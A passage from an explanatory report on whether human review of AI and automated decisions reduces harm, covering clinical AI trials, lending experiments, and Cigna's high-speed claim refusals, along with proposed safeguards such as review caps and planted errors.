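All the scores so far come from written cases, old images, simulations or judgments about care plans, not counts of patients who were hurt. The Penda trial did measure harm to patients. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

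The raw figures are slightly better for the clinicians without AI, but the two groups treated different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without AI and 90 saw one with it. After adjusting for the clinic and the individual officer, the researchers found 23% lower odds of treatment failure with AI. That result could be due to chance, because the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

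Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to show whether AI Consult reduces them, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. The researchers estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences, so the tool may prevent some serious harm that this trial was too small to show. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to a child's heart problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

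The notes improved much more clearly than the patients' health. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues had found much the same in an earlier, larger study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). They compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool, and independent physicians judged a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. But 3.8% of their patients later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which developed the model.

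AI feedback can improve a clinician's notes without improving care as much. Abaluck and colleagues selected 59 visits in Nigeria where the stakes or the AI's effect seemed large, and had two groups of physicians judge the same care plans. When academic physicians read only the records, the share of plans in which they found errors was about 16 percentage points lower after AI feedback. When the judges were physicians who had examined the patients, the drop was less than four points and not statistically significant.

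The academic physicians may have been better at foreseeing long-term risks, particularly from high blood pressure. Or the clinic physicians may have known things about the patients that nobody had written down. Either way, a hospital that judges its reviewers only by their notes could overestimate how much they help.

Results from breast screening in Sweden are more favourable to clinicians working with AI. Two radiologists there normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard or to a system in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. False alarms were only slightly more common, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

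Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include some that the radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse by this measure.

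MASAI is good evidence for a well-designed assisted workflow. It also shows that a clinic can sometimes remove a human check safely, since one radiologist instead of two read most of the women's mammograms. It can't show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary, because at least one read every mammogram. No large trial appears to have randomly assigned patients to an AI's decisions with or without a clinician's prior review and compared the harm.

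Clinicians in real practice may also be less easily led by AI than those in experiments. Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, checked whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical model could not reliably distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, which the researchers took as strong evidence against direct copying. The result could also mean that physicians paid little attention to the chatbot, or that its assessments mostly matched what they already thought.

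### Loss of skill

A reviewer who catches errors today may catch fewer after years of relying on the AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this risk at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, before and after its introduction.

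In colonoscopies done without AI, physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The physicians were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. If the AI caused the drop, it weakened their unaided performance within a few months.

The study can't establish that AI use caused the drop, because it compared two periods instead of randomly assigning physicians to use AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed in the meantime. A lower adenoma detection rate is also only a warning sign of harm to patients and doesn't show how many developed cancer. But a drop of that size would matter to any institution that relies on its reviewers. In the earlier model of one review, where later correction undoes only 10% of the harm, a reviewer whose catch rate fell from 50% to 40% would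 prevent $18 less harm per case.

At Penda, AI Consult seemed to have the opposite effect. The share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the 2025 study. Korom and colleagues suggest that the clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the AI flagged them. Or they may have been learning what to type to avoid triggering alerts. A clinic could find out which by switching the tool off for a few weeks and having a physician count the clinicians' errors.

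## Does human review reduce harm in lending?

A lender can check its reviewers' work more easily than a clinic can, because its records show which borrowers repaid. They don't show which refused applicants would have repaid, so research on lending measures lenders' losses better than harm to applicants. A wrong decision can hurt a lender that loses money on a default, an applicant wrongly refused a loan, or a borrower who should not have been given one. Human review may reduce harm to one of them without helping the others.

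### Reviewers with a fair AI and a discriminatory one

The closest test of whether bankers correct a biased AI is an online experiment from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions.

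The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. In the lending task, each applicant borrowed the equivalent of €4.30, which tripled, and chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers trained two models to predict who would send back the most. The "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

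Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, one saw the fair model's grades and one saw the generic model's. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had sent back, so they had a reason to pick people who would repay.

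To measure bias, the researchers estimated how much gender and nationality affected an applicant's chance of being chosen, after allowing for age, education, income and interview score:

| Group | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Still favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, despite the warning. They followed neither closely, and even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The final analysis shows that the grades still influenced them enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. An early account of the project, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), had described them as largely ignoring the AI's advice.

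A reviewer who follows an AI's recommendations only slightly more than half the time weakens the effect of both discriminatory and fair models. The generic AI might well have discriminated more if it had decided alone. But the experiment shows that the professionals treated a model they knew to be biased with no more suspicion than one designed to be fair.

Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time, though this result may overstate how good the models were, because the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants. The results also point to a conflict between profit and fairness. In the lending task, the generic model discriminated but was 91.7% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the fair model, so a bank that cared only about repayment would have preferred the generic one.

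In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

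The experiment differs from real underwriting. The stakes were a few euros, and participants had to choose between two strangers instead of deciding whether a particular person should get a loan. The main estimates also appear to combine the bankers with the HR staff. Most importantly, participants saw only the six characteristics on the screen, so they couldn't get information the software didn't have, as the underwriter did by phoning the plumber.

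### Fairer shortlists in Danish recruiting

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reached a more hopeful result in a study of real recruiters. It analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through the suggestions before searching the database themselves, or skip them.

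Kaya and Bogers compared women's chance of making a list with men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. The ratio averaged 0.70 for the AI's top suggestions. It was 0.81 for the candidates recruiters contacted after searching without the AI, and 0.85 when recruiters looked at the suggestions first. Most of the improvement came from recruiters' own searches after seeing the AI's list, where the ratio was 0.88, compared with 0.79 for candidates they took from the list.

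The recruiters thus corrected part of the AI's imbalance. But they chose when to use the AI, partly based on how hard a vacancy looked and its industry. The AI's suggestions were also slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used them (0.71) than for all vacancies (0.70). Some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore come from differences between the vacancies.

There are better reasons to doubt that the result carries over to lending. A recruiter who finds too few women on a list can look for more, while an underwriter can only approve or refuse the people who applied. The recruiters may also have been aiming for a diverse list, consciously or not, but US law bars a lender from approving a woman because it has approved too few women that week. Finally, a loan can default, a risk with no equivalent in a list of candidates. If an underwriter balances his approvals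 by lending to people who can't repay, both the bank and those borrowers are worse off.

### Defaults

An economist argued in an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014) that loan officers, despite their biases, added value to an automated lending model that had more than 700 data points on each borrower. The economist called lending an area where "man can still beat the machines". The largest experiment since then found the opposite.

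In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which bought loans from dealerships. The lender randomly assigned each application to an underwriter or to new software that could underwrite a loan without human involvement. About two million applications produced some 140,000 loans. The software's loans were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, or 6.8% in relative terms, which implies default rates of roughly 21.9% for the software's loans and 23.5% for the underwriters'.

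According to the abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, the underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. This casts some doubt on the usual plan of letting software handle the easy applications and sending the hard ones to a person.

Part of the problem was the underwriters' goals, since lenders bid against each other for the dealerships' loans. This lender restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter could make a more competitive offer on a risky loan just below that limit. Jansen and colleagues reported in 2021 that, among loans just below the limit, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower for the software's loans than for the underwriters'.

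The car-loan experiment compares a person with a machine, but it doesn't test an assisted workflow, in which an underwriter sees the machine's recommendation before deciding. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) came closer. It studied 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, a form of lending that lets business customers pay later. The same AI-based platform gave every supplier a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. A random half also got a slider to adjust the recommendation using their own knowledge.

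Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among the suppliers with the slider than among those without it, and the share of their lending that went to debt collectors also fell more. Costello and colleagues counted a payment as a default as soon as it was late, so these defaults were much less serious than those on the car loans.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies without public accounts or a social media presence. The slider made no measurable difference for customers with more information available to the model, and it made payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. The suppliers without a slider could also depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, and one of them sat on the platform's advisory board.

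Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2024) describes another field experiment, at an Asian microloan company. People working with the AI had fewer defaults than the AI alone only when they had both extensive information about the applicant and an explanation of the AI's prediction. Having both seems to have made them reconsider facts that the model had given too little weight. A bank that shows its underwriters a score and a one-paragraph summary gives them neither the extensive information nor the explanation.

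### Profits

A lender can raise profits by charging more as well as by reducing defaults, and the car lender's software did both. Its loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' loans and had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. On a five-year loan of $15,000 at 18%, that increase would cost the borrower about $3.60 a month, or about $220 in total. Part of the gain from automation therefore came from charging borrowers more, and they might have preferred an underwriter keen to win their business.

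Order volumes also rose by 68% more for the suppliers with a slider than for the other suppliers. Costello and colleagues suggest that the suppliers with a slider accepted riskier customers in exchange for future sales, which a model trained only to predict late payment would not do. The researchers could not match orders to individual customers, so it is unclear whether the extra sales outweighed the extra risk.

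The most detailed evidence on what makes a reviewer profitable comes from a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company let AI decide every application. It then brought loan officers back because the AI was refusing so many applicants that the business had trouble growing. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to make up for the risk. Complaints about wrong decisions were not the reason for the change. Under the new system, an officer reads the AI's report, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the decision.

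*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the profit on each loan that officers approved in 2024 with an estimate of its profit on the AI's terms. The officers lent more, for longer and at lower interest rates than the AI recommended. Their loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, slightly less than the estimated 13,377 yuan on the AI's terms. The officers did better than the AI on 52% of loans, but their worst decisions cost enough to bring their average below the AI's.

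The officers' contribution depended heavily on the circumstances. These are the differences from other loans, as a percentage of the amount lent:

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| The officer noted that the borrower had family support | +0.9 points |
| The officer recorded an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.6 points |
| The officer approved the loan in the last working hour of a Friday | −0.6 points |
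| The officer and the borrower came from the same place | −1.1 points |
| The borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.4 points |

The first two rows list things an officer can learn in a conversation but a model may miss. For instance, a lawsuit looks bad in a database, but one officer noted that the client was the plaintiff. The other rows reflect haste, favouritism and difficulty with complicated finances. These are correlations, so something else about the loans could explain some of them.

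In July 2024 the company began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated its officers. After that, the officers' use of interview information added more to profits, and most signs of favouritism and haste did less damage. Complexity and fatigue did more damage than before, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about. Holding reviewers responsible for results therefore seems to have improved their motives without giving them more capacity.

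### Applicants the AI would have refused

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the Zhejiang officers approved. These borrowers benefited most clearly from human review of anyone in the field studies, because under the earlier system the company would have lent them nothing. An owner whose son was willing to help with the interest could explain this to an officer, but not to the software.

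It is harder to say how many of those overrides were right. In their main estimate, Chen and colleagues assume that the company would still have lent to applicants the AI recommended refusing, on terms the AI had suggested. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how well the officers set loan terms than of whether they should have made the loans. The data also leave out everyone the officers refused, including any applicants the AI would have accepted.

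Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that in a second field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*, loan evaluators working with an algorithm rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. He gave no figures. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases, and evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse.

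The evaluators helped most when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. The plumber's file might show perfect repayment during the same two months that the model took as a sign of a failing business. An underwriter who saw both reasons would have grounds to phone her. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons didn't make them disagree with it much more often, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree.

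### Racial gaps

None of the experiments so far measured racial gaps. Two large US studies did, but they compared automated lenders with traditional ones and didn't test people reviewing an AI's decisions.

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues examined the prices of mortgages on which the lender bore little or no risk of default because a government-backed company or insurer had taken it on. Differences in risk should therefore not have affected the price much, yet Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest than comparable borrowers, costing them more than $450 million a year in total. Online lenders that relied on algorithms had gaps similar to other lenders' on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies, but smaller gaps on some FHA-insured mortgages.

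An earlier version of the study put the gap 40% lower at algorithmic lenders, and people still quote that figure. The published results are more mixed and suggest that removing the loan officer can reduce discrimination in pricing but often doesn't, perhaps because an algorithm can learn which customers are less likely to shop around.

Automation had a clearer effect on who got a loan at all. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Howell, Kuchler and colleagues studied the Paycheck Protection Program, under which US lenders made government-guaranteed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Black-owned businesses got their loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. Traditional banks also lent more to Black-owned businesses when they automated their processing.

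Human bias was only one of the explanations, since automation also made small loans cheaper to process and let banks serve customers further away. Differences in where owners applied and in fraud rates could not fully account for the results. The study is good evidence that people can be an obstacle to fair access. But the lenders bore no credit risk and so did hardly any underwriting, which makes the study weak evidence of how an AI would treat the same businesses if it had to predict who would repay.

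### Why supervisors watch overrides

US banking supervisors have long worried about staff overriding credit scores. Their *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) listed three warning signs: unclear guidance on exceptions, poor records of the reasons for them, and a relatively high rate of overrides. In a low-side override, an underwriter approves someone who scored below the cut-off; in a high-side override, the underwriter refuses someone who scored above it.

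Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants score just below a bank's cut-off. The model would refuse them all. Underwriters approve 150 of the white applicants and 90 of the Black applicants, writing down a plausible reason each time. All 240 people are better off than if the model had decided alone, and no single file looks unfair. But the underwriters have created a gap of six percentage points in approval rates between white and Black applicants with the same scores.

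This can happen without hostility. An underwriter may find it easier to believe an explanation from someone whose life resembles his own, or be more likely to pick up the phone. The professionals in the European experiment tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality when asked, and the Zhejiang officers did worse on loans to people from their own home town.

The 2026 change to Regulation B does little to remove this risk. Treating similar applicants differently because of their race is still illegal, and uneven overrides can be evidence of it. American lenders therefore have a reason to keep overrides rare, well documented and similar across groups. A German bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR has almost the opposite incentive, since it must show that its underwriters have real influence over the result.

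Human discretion can also shape a model before anyone reviews its output. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI underwriting models for unequal effects and had trained them on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also allegedly had a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

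No court ruled on these allegations, but they show why adding an underwriter at the end may not help. If a model has learned from underwriters' past decisions, a reviewer with the same habits will find its recommendations reasonable. The college default rate would be just as hard to catch, because in a single file it looks like an ordinary fact about the applicant's education.

### Whom review helps

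Human review benefits the lender in a fairly narrow set of cases. The reviewer needs information that the model lacks, as with small private companies with little data on them, and no strong reason to approve too many loans. This is consistent with Vaccaro's pooled experiments, where people improved on an AI mainly when they were better than it at the task. The car-loan experiment suggests that software makes better decisions than people on complex consumer loans, where banks might most want a person's judgment.

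A wrongly refused applicant often has more to gain from human review than the lender does. The plumber's bank lends only when it puts the chance of default below 7%. That limit would make sense if the bank earned about £600 on each loan that was repaid and lost £8,000 on each default. Suppose underwriters approve 100 people the model refused, and 93 of them repay. Those 93 people get a loan they can afford, but the bank earns £55,800 from them and loses £56,000 on the other seven, so it is £200 worse off before it pays the underwriters.

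That is a reason for regulators to give refused applicants a right to human review instead of relying on lenders to offer it.

The other seven borrowers would have been better off if the underwriters had not overturned the refusals. There is little evidence that human review protects people like them. The car lender's underwriters made more loans that failed than the software did, particularly when a risky loan would help them win business. None of the field studies followed borrowers after a default to see who lost a car or a business, so the harm to this group is the least well measured. A bank would probably prevent more unaffordable loans by tightening the model's limits than by having an underwriter approve each loan.

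The benefit to refused applicants also depends on which ones the underwriter investigates. He phoned the plumber, but he may not phone the next self-employed applicant with a gap in her income. The bank could make this less arbitrary by requiring the same call before refusing anyone within a few points of the cut-off, and comparing the results across groups every few months.

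## When does human sign-off become a formality, and what prevents it?

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. Company documents showed that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and Cigna's doctors had signed these refusals electronically.

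### What the doctors signed

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", uses a list of tests and treatments and the conditions for which Cigna considers each one necessary. Software compares the codes on a bill with the list, and if they match, Cigna pays. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said the medical directors rejected these claims in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

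Cigna (2023) called ProPublica's coverage inaccurate. The company says it uses its PxDx claim-checking software for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after treatment, so no patient goes without care. It also says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that most patients owe nothing extra after a refusal because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them. Claims with mismatched codes go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

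The company also says that PxDx involves no AI, and Cigna (2025) denied in court filings that it is even an "algorithm". This makes little difference to the value of the doctor's signature, because a doctor who signs a list of refusals without examining them adds nothing, whether the list came from a language model or a simple table of codes.

If the 94% also applies to early 2022, the 300,000 refusals came from about five million claims. Cigna thus let software approve claims alone and sent the refusals to a person. California now requires insurers to divide the work this way, and many lenders choose to, but at Cigna this did not ensure that the person looked at the refusals.

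Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge took their allegations as true, as judges do at this stage. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the software. The judge disagreed, finding that a plan with this wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged that Cigna broke California's rule that only a licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

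The ruling was a partial win for the patients. The judge dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the patients could not challenge the use of PxDx because Cigna provided evidence that it had not used PxDx on their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

The remaining patients asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of three million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Lawyers for both sides proposed finishing their written arguments on that request by March 2027 (Morbey and Nicholson, *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed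 claims in the way the patients allege.

### The arithmetic of review

According to ProPublica, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or about 3,000 a day over about 40 working days. Reviewing 3,000 claims takes an hour at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 200 hours at four minutes each, a full day's work for 25 doctors.

Any institution can do this calculation before it launches a system. Suppose a reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews and reads 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult:

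| Time per case | Cases per day | Words the reviewer can read per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 18,000 | 5 |
| 30 seconds | 720 | 120 |
| 2 minutes | 180 | 480 |
| 4 minutes | 90 | 960 |
| 12 minutes | 30 | 2,880 |

A physician can read a drafted renewal and the latest test results in two minutes, but not also phone the man on lisinopril to ask about new medicines. An underwriter with twelve minutes might be able to skim a year of the plumber's bank statements or call her, but probably not both.

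An average of 1.2 seconds per claim left Cigna's doctors almost no time for careful work on difficult cases. Even if they had spent no time on the other claims, they could have given ten minutes to only one claim in 500.

Cigna wanted a fast review because a proper one was expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual review of a refusal, by a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each refusal had cost $200 to process, Cigna would have lost $65 on each one. Requiring proper review would therefore have protected these patients even if the reviewers had agreed with every refusal, because paying the claims would have been cheaper.

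Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, defended it on the same grounds, saying that manual review would add administrative expense and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care. That is a fair argument for automating a good list, but it leaves the purpose of the doctor's signature unexplained.

### Why reviewers stop checking

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can miss errors because they are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

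A reviewer of AI output faces a problem similar to that of those radiologists, although they were looking for cancer rather than an AI's mistakes. If she reviews 180 cases a day and the AI's error rate is 1%, she sees about two errors a day. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1%, she sees about one a week. The experiments with clinicians suggest that a run of good drafts can leave her less ready for it.

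When a human colleague doesn't understand a case, their note about it is often vague or muddled. A language model's fluent writing removes that warning too. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a database with no matching record returns nothing, while a language model always returns something, and its tone doesn't reliably show whether evidence supports the answer. A draft refusal for the plumber would read just as smoothly if the model had misunderstood her two months without income.

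A reviewer also needs something to check the output against. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent to them for refusal lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A doctor who sees only that two codes don't match can confirm the mismatch but can't tell whether the patient needed the test.

Employers can discourage checking by rewarding speed. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared PxDx cases. A later article, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reports that Cigna's dashboards also listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve care in advance. One doctor recalled medical directors complaining that they couldn't do the job well in that time. Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims. But pressure to be fast can still lead them to refuse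 claims if agreeing with the software takes a click and disagreeing means opening a file.

Disagreeing is also risky for the reviewer. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that people may hesitate to overrule a system in case it later proves right. In lending, this fear mostly hurts applicants. An underwriter who overrules a refusal has his name on the loan file if the borrower defaults, but the bank will probably never find out if he lets a wrong refusal stand.

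### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies cause harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can win approval for a tool that the public might otherwise reject by promising that an official will always make the final decision. If the tool then fails, the official takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

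Green wrote about governments, but his argument fits the Cigna case well. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. Cigna could hardly have defended fully automatic refusals in a state that requires a doctor's review, but the signatures let it argue that doctors had reviewed the claims.

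Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the system. He does not conclude that they should simply remove the human.

Other researchers accept that oversight often fails and have tried to define when it succeeds. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that the overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. According to the former employees, Cigna's medical directors lacked access to the facts, and the scorecards gave them a reason to put speed ahead of accuracy. Their authority to reject a refusal would have been of little use without the patient's file.

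Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding levels of success. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she spots wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts good ones well enough that she and the AI together do better than either alone. A bank that justifies an assisted workflow by saying a human improves the AI's decisions is claiming synergy, which evidence from medicine and lending supports only in some circumstances.

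The EDPS proposes that, by default, an institution whose reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were acting autonomously and apply effective oversight. Empty signatures would then be less useful to the institution, because an underwriter's signature would no longer count as proof that a person had decided.

These replies show that oversight need not fail, but they don't show that institutions will meet the conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* offers a framework and a template for documenting oversight, but a bank could fill in the template without finding out whether its underwriters catch any errors. Langer and Baum worked on both this paper and the 2024 one, so neither independently supports the other. The review by Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them. Green's demand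 for evidence before launch is therefore still sound, and the newer work helps by explaining what that evidence should cover.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can't simply copy it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment with 199 people who chose ingredients for healthier meals. Participants relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to think first than when they were only given an explanation. They also tended to dislike the most effective designs.

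Clinical officers at Penda's clinics in Kenya already make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, but the trial there did not compare this with showing the advice first. The health workers in the Nigerian study also judged first, and still chose poorly among the AI's suggestions. Judging first helps only if the reviewer's judgement is good. It also takes time, so a bank might require it for a random tenth of cases.

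An institution can send only some cases to a person, which leaves more time for each, but it must choose the right ones. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups of the same model. In every set-up, she flagged an answer for human review if the model's score fell below 0.99. This rule flagged 0.9% of answers in one set-up and 41.0% in another. At those rates, the bank with 2,000 loan applications a month would review either 18 or 820 of them.

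An alternative is to ask the AI several times and flag the cases where its answers differ. In Yorke's results, all eight set-ups agreed on about three-quarters of the questions, but roughly a fifth of those shared answers differed from the human coders' labels. A reviewer who saw only the disputed questions would have missed these. The flagging was hypothetical, and nobody reviewed the cases.

The best evidence from real work comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial, though it used the AI's score only to choose which mammograms got a second reader. Insurers have routinely sent only adverse decisions to human reviewers for years, but the Cigna case shows that this isn't enough by itself.

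One possible safeguard is to cap how many decisions a person reviews in a day. US federal rules already limit laboratory workers who examine cervical smears under a microscope to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which leaves nearly five minutes for each. Only the fastest workers are meant to reach that limit. No one appears to have run a trial of a similar cap for people who review AI decisions. Such a cap would at least make it harder for a clinic to give one physician 240 renewals a day, provided the clinic could not count a batch of 50 as one review.

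Planted errors can test whether reviewers are still checking. Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tell the screener whether she caught them. The mammogram study shows that a hospital can do something similar without disrupting its work. For lending and AI-drafted prescriptions, the evidence comes mostly from simulations, such as the experiments in which physicians edited faulty drafts.

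A bank could test an underwriter by adding a fictitious applicant with an obvious miscalculation to his queue, then withdrawing the case before any letter went out. It would need many such cases to judge one person, because an underwriter who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. The test also covers only errors that someone thought to plant. A physician might catch every wrong dose in the drafts and still miss that the patient takes spironolactone, which isn't in the record.

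Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. He then went to an independent reviewer, who found the test necessary. By the time Cigna paid, seven months had passed.

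Second review is common, and the high success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage shows that it can reverse many refusals. Van Terheyden's case suggests that it works better when the second reviewer sees the full record and doesn't work for the organisation that refused. A bank could get some of this independence cheaply by hiding the first underwriter's decision from the second. Cervical screening laboratories must recheck at least 10% of the smears that staff found negative.

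Human sign-off can become a formality when reviewers lack the power to stop the system. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

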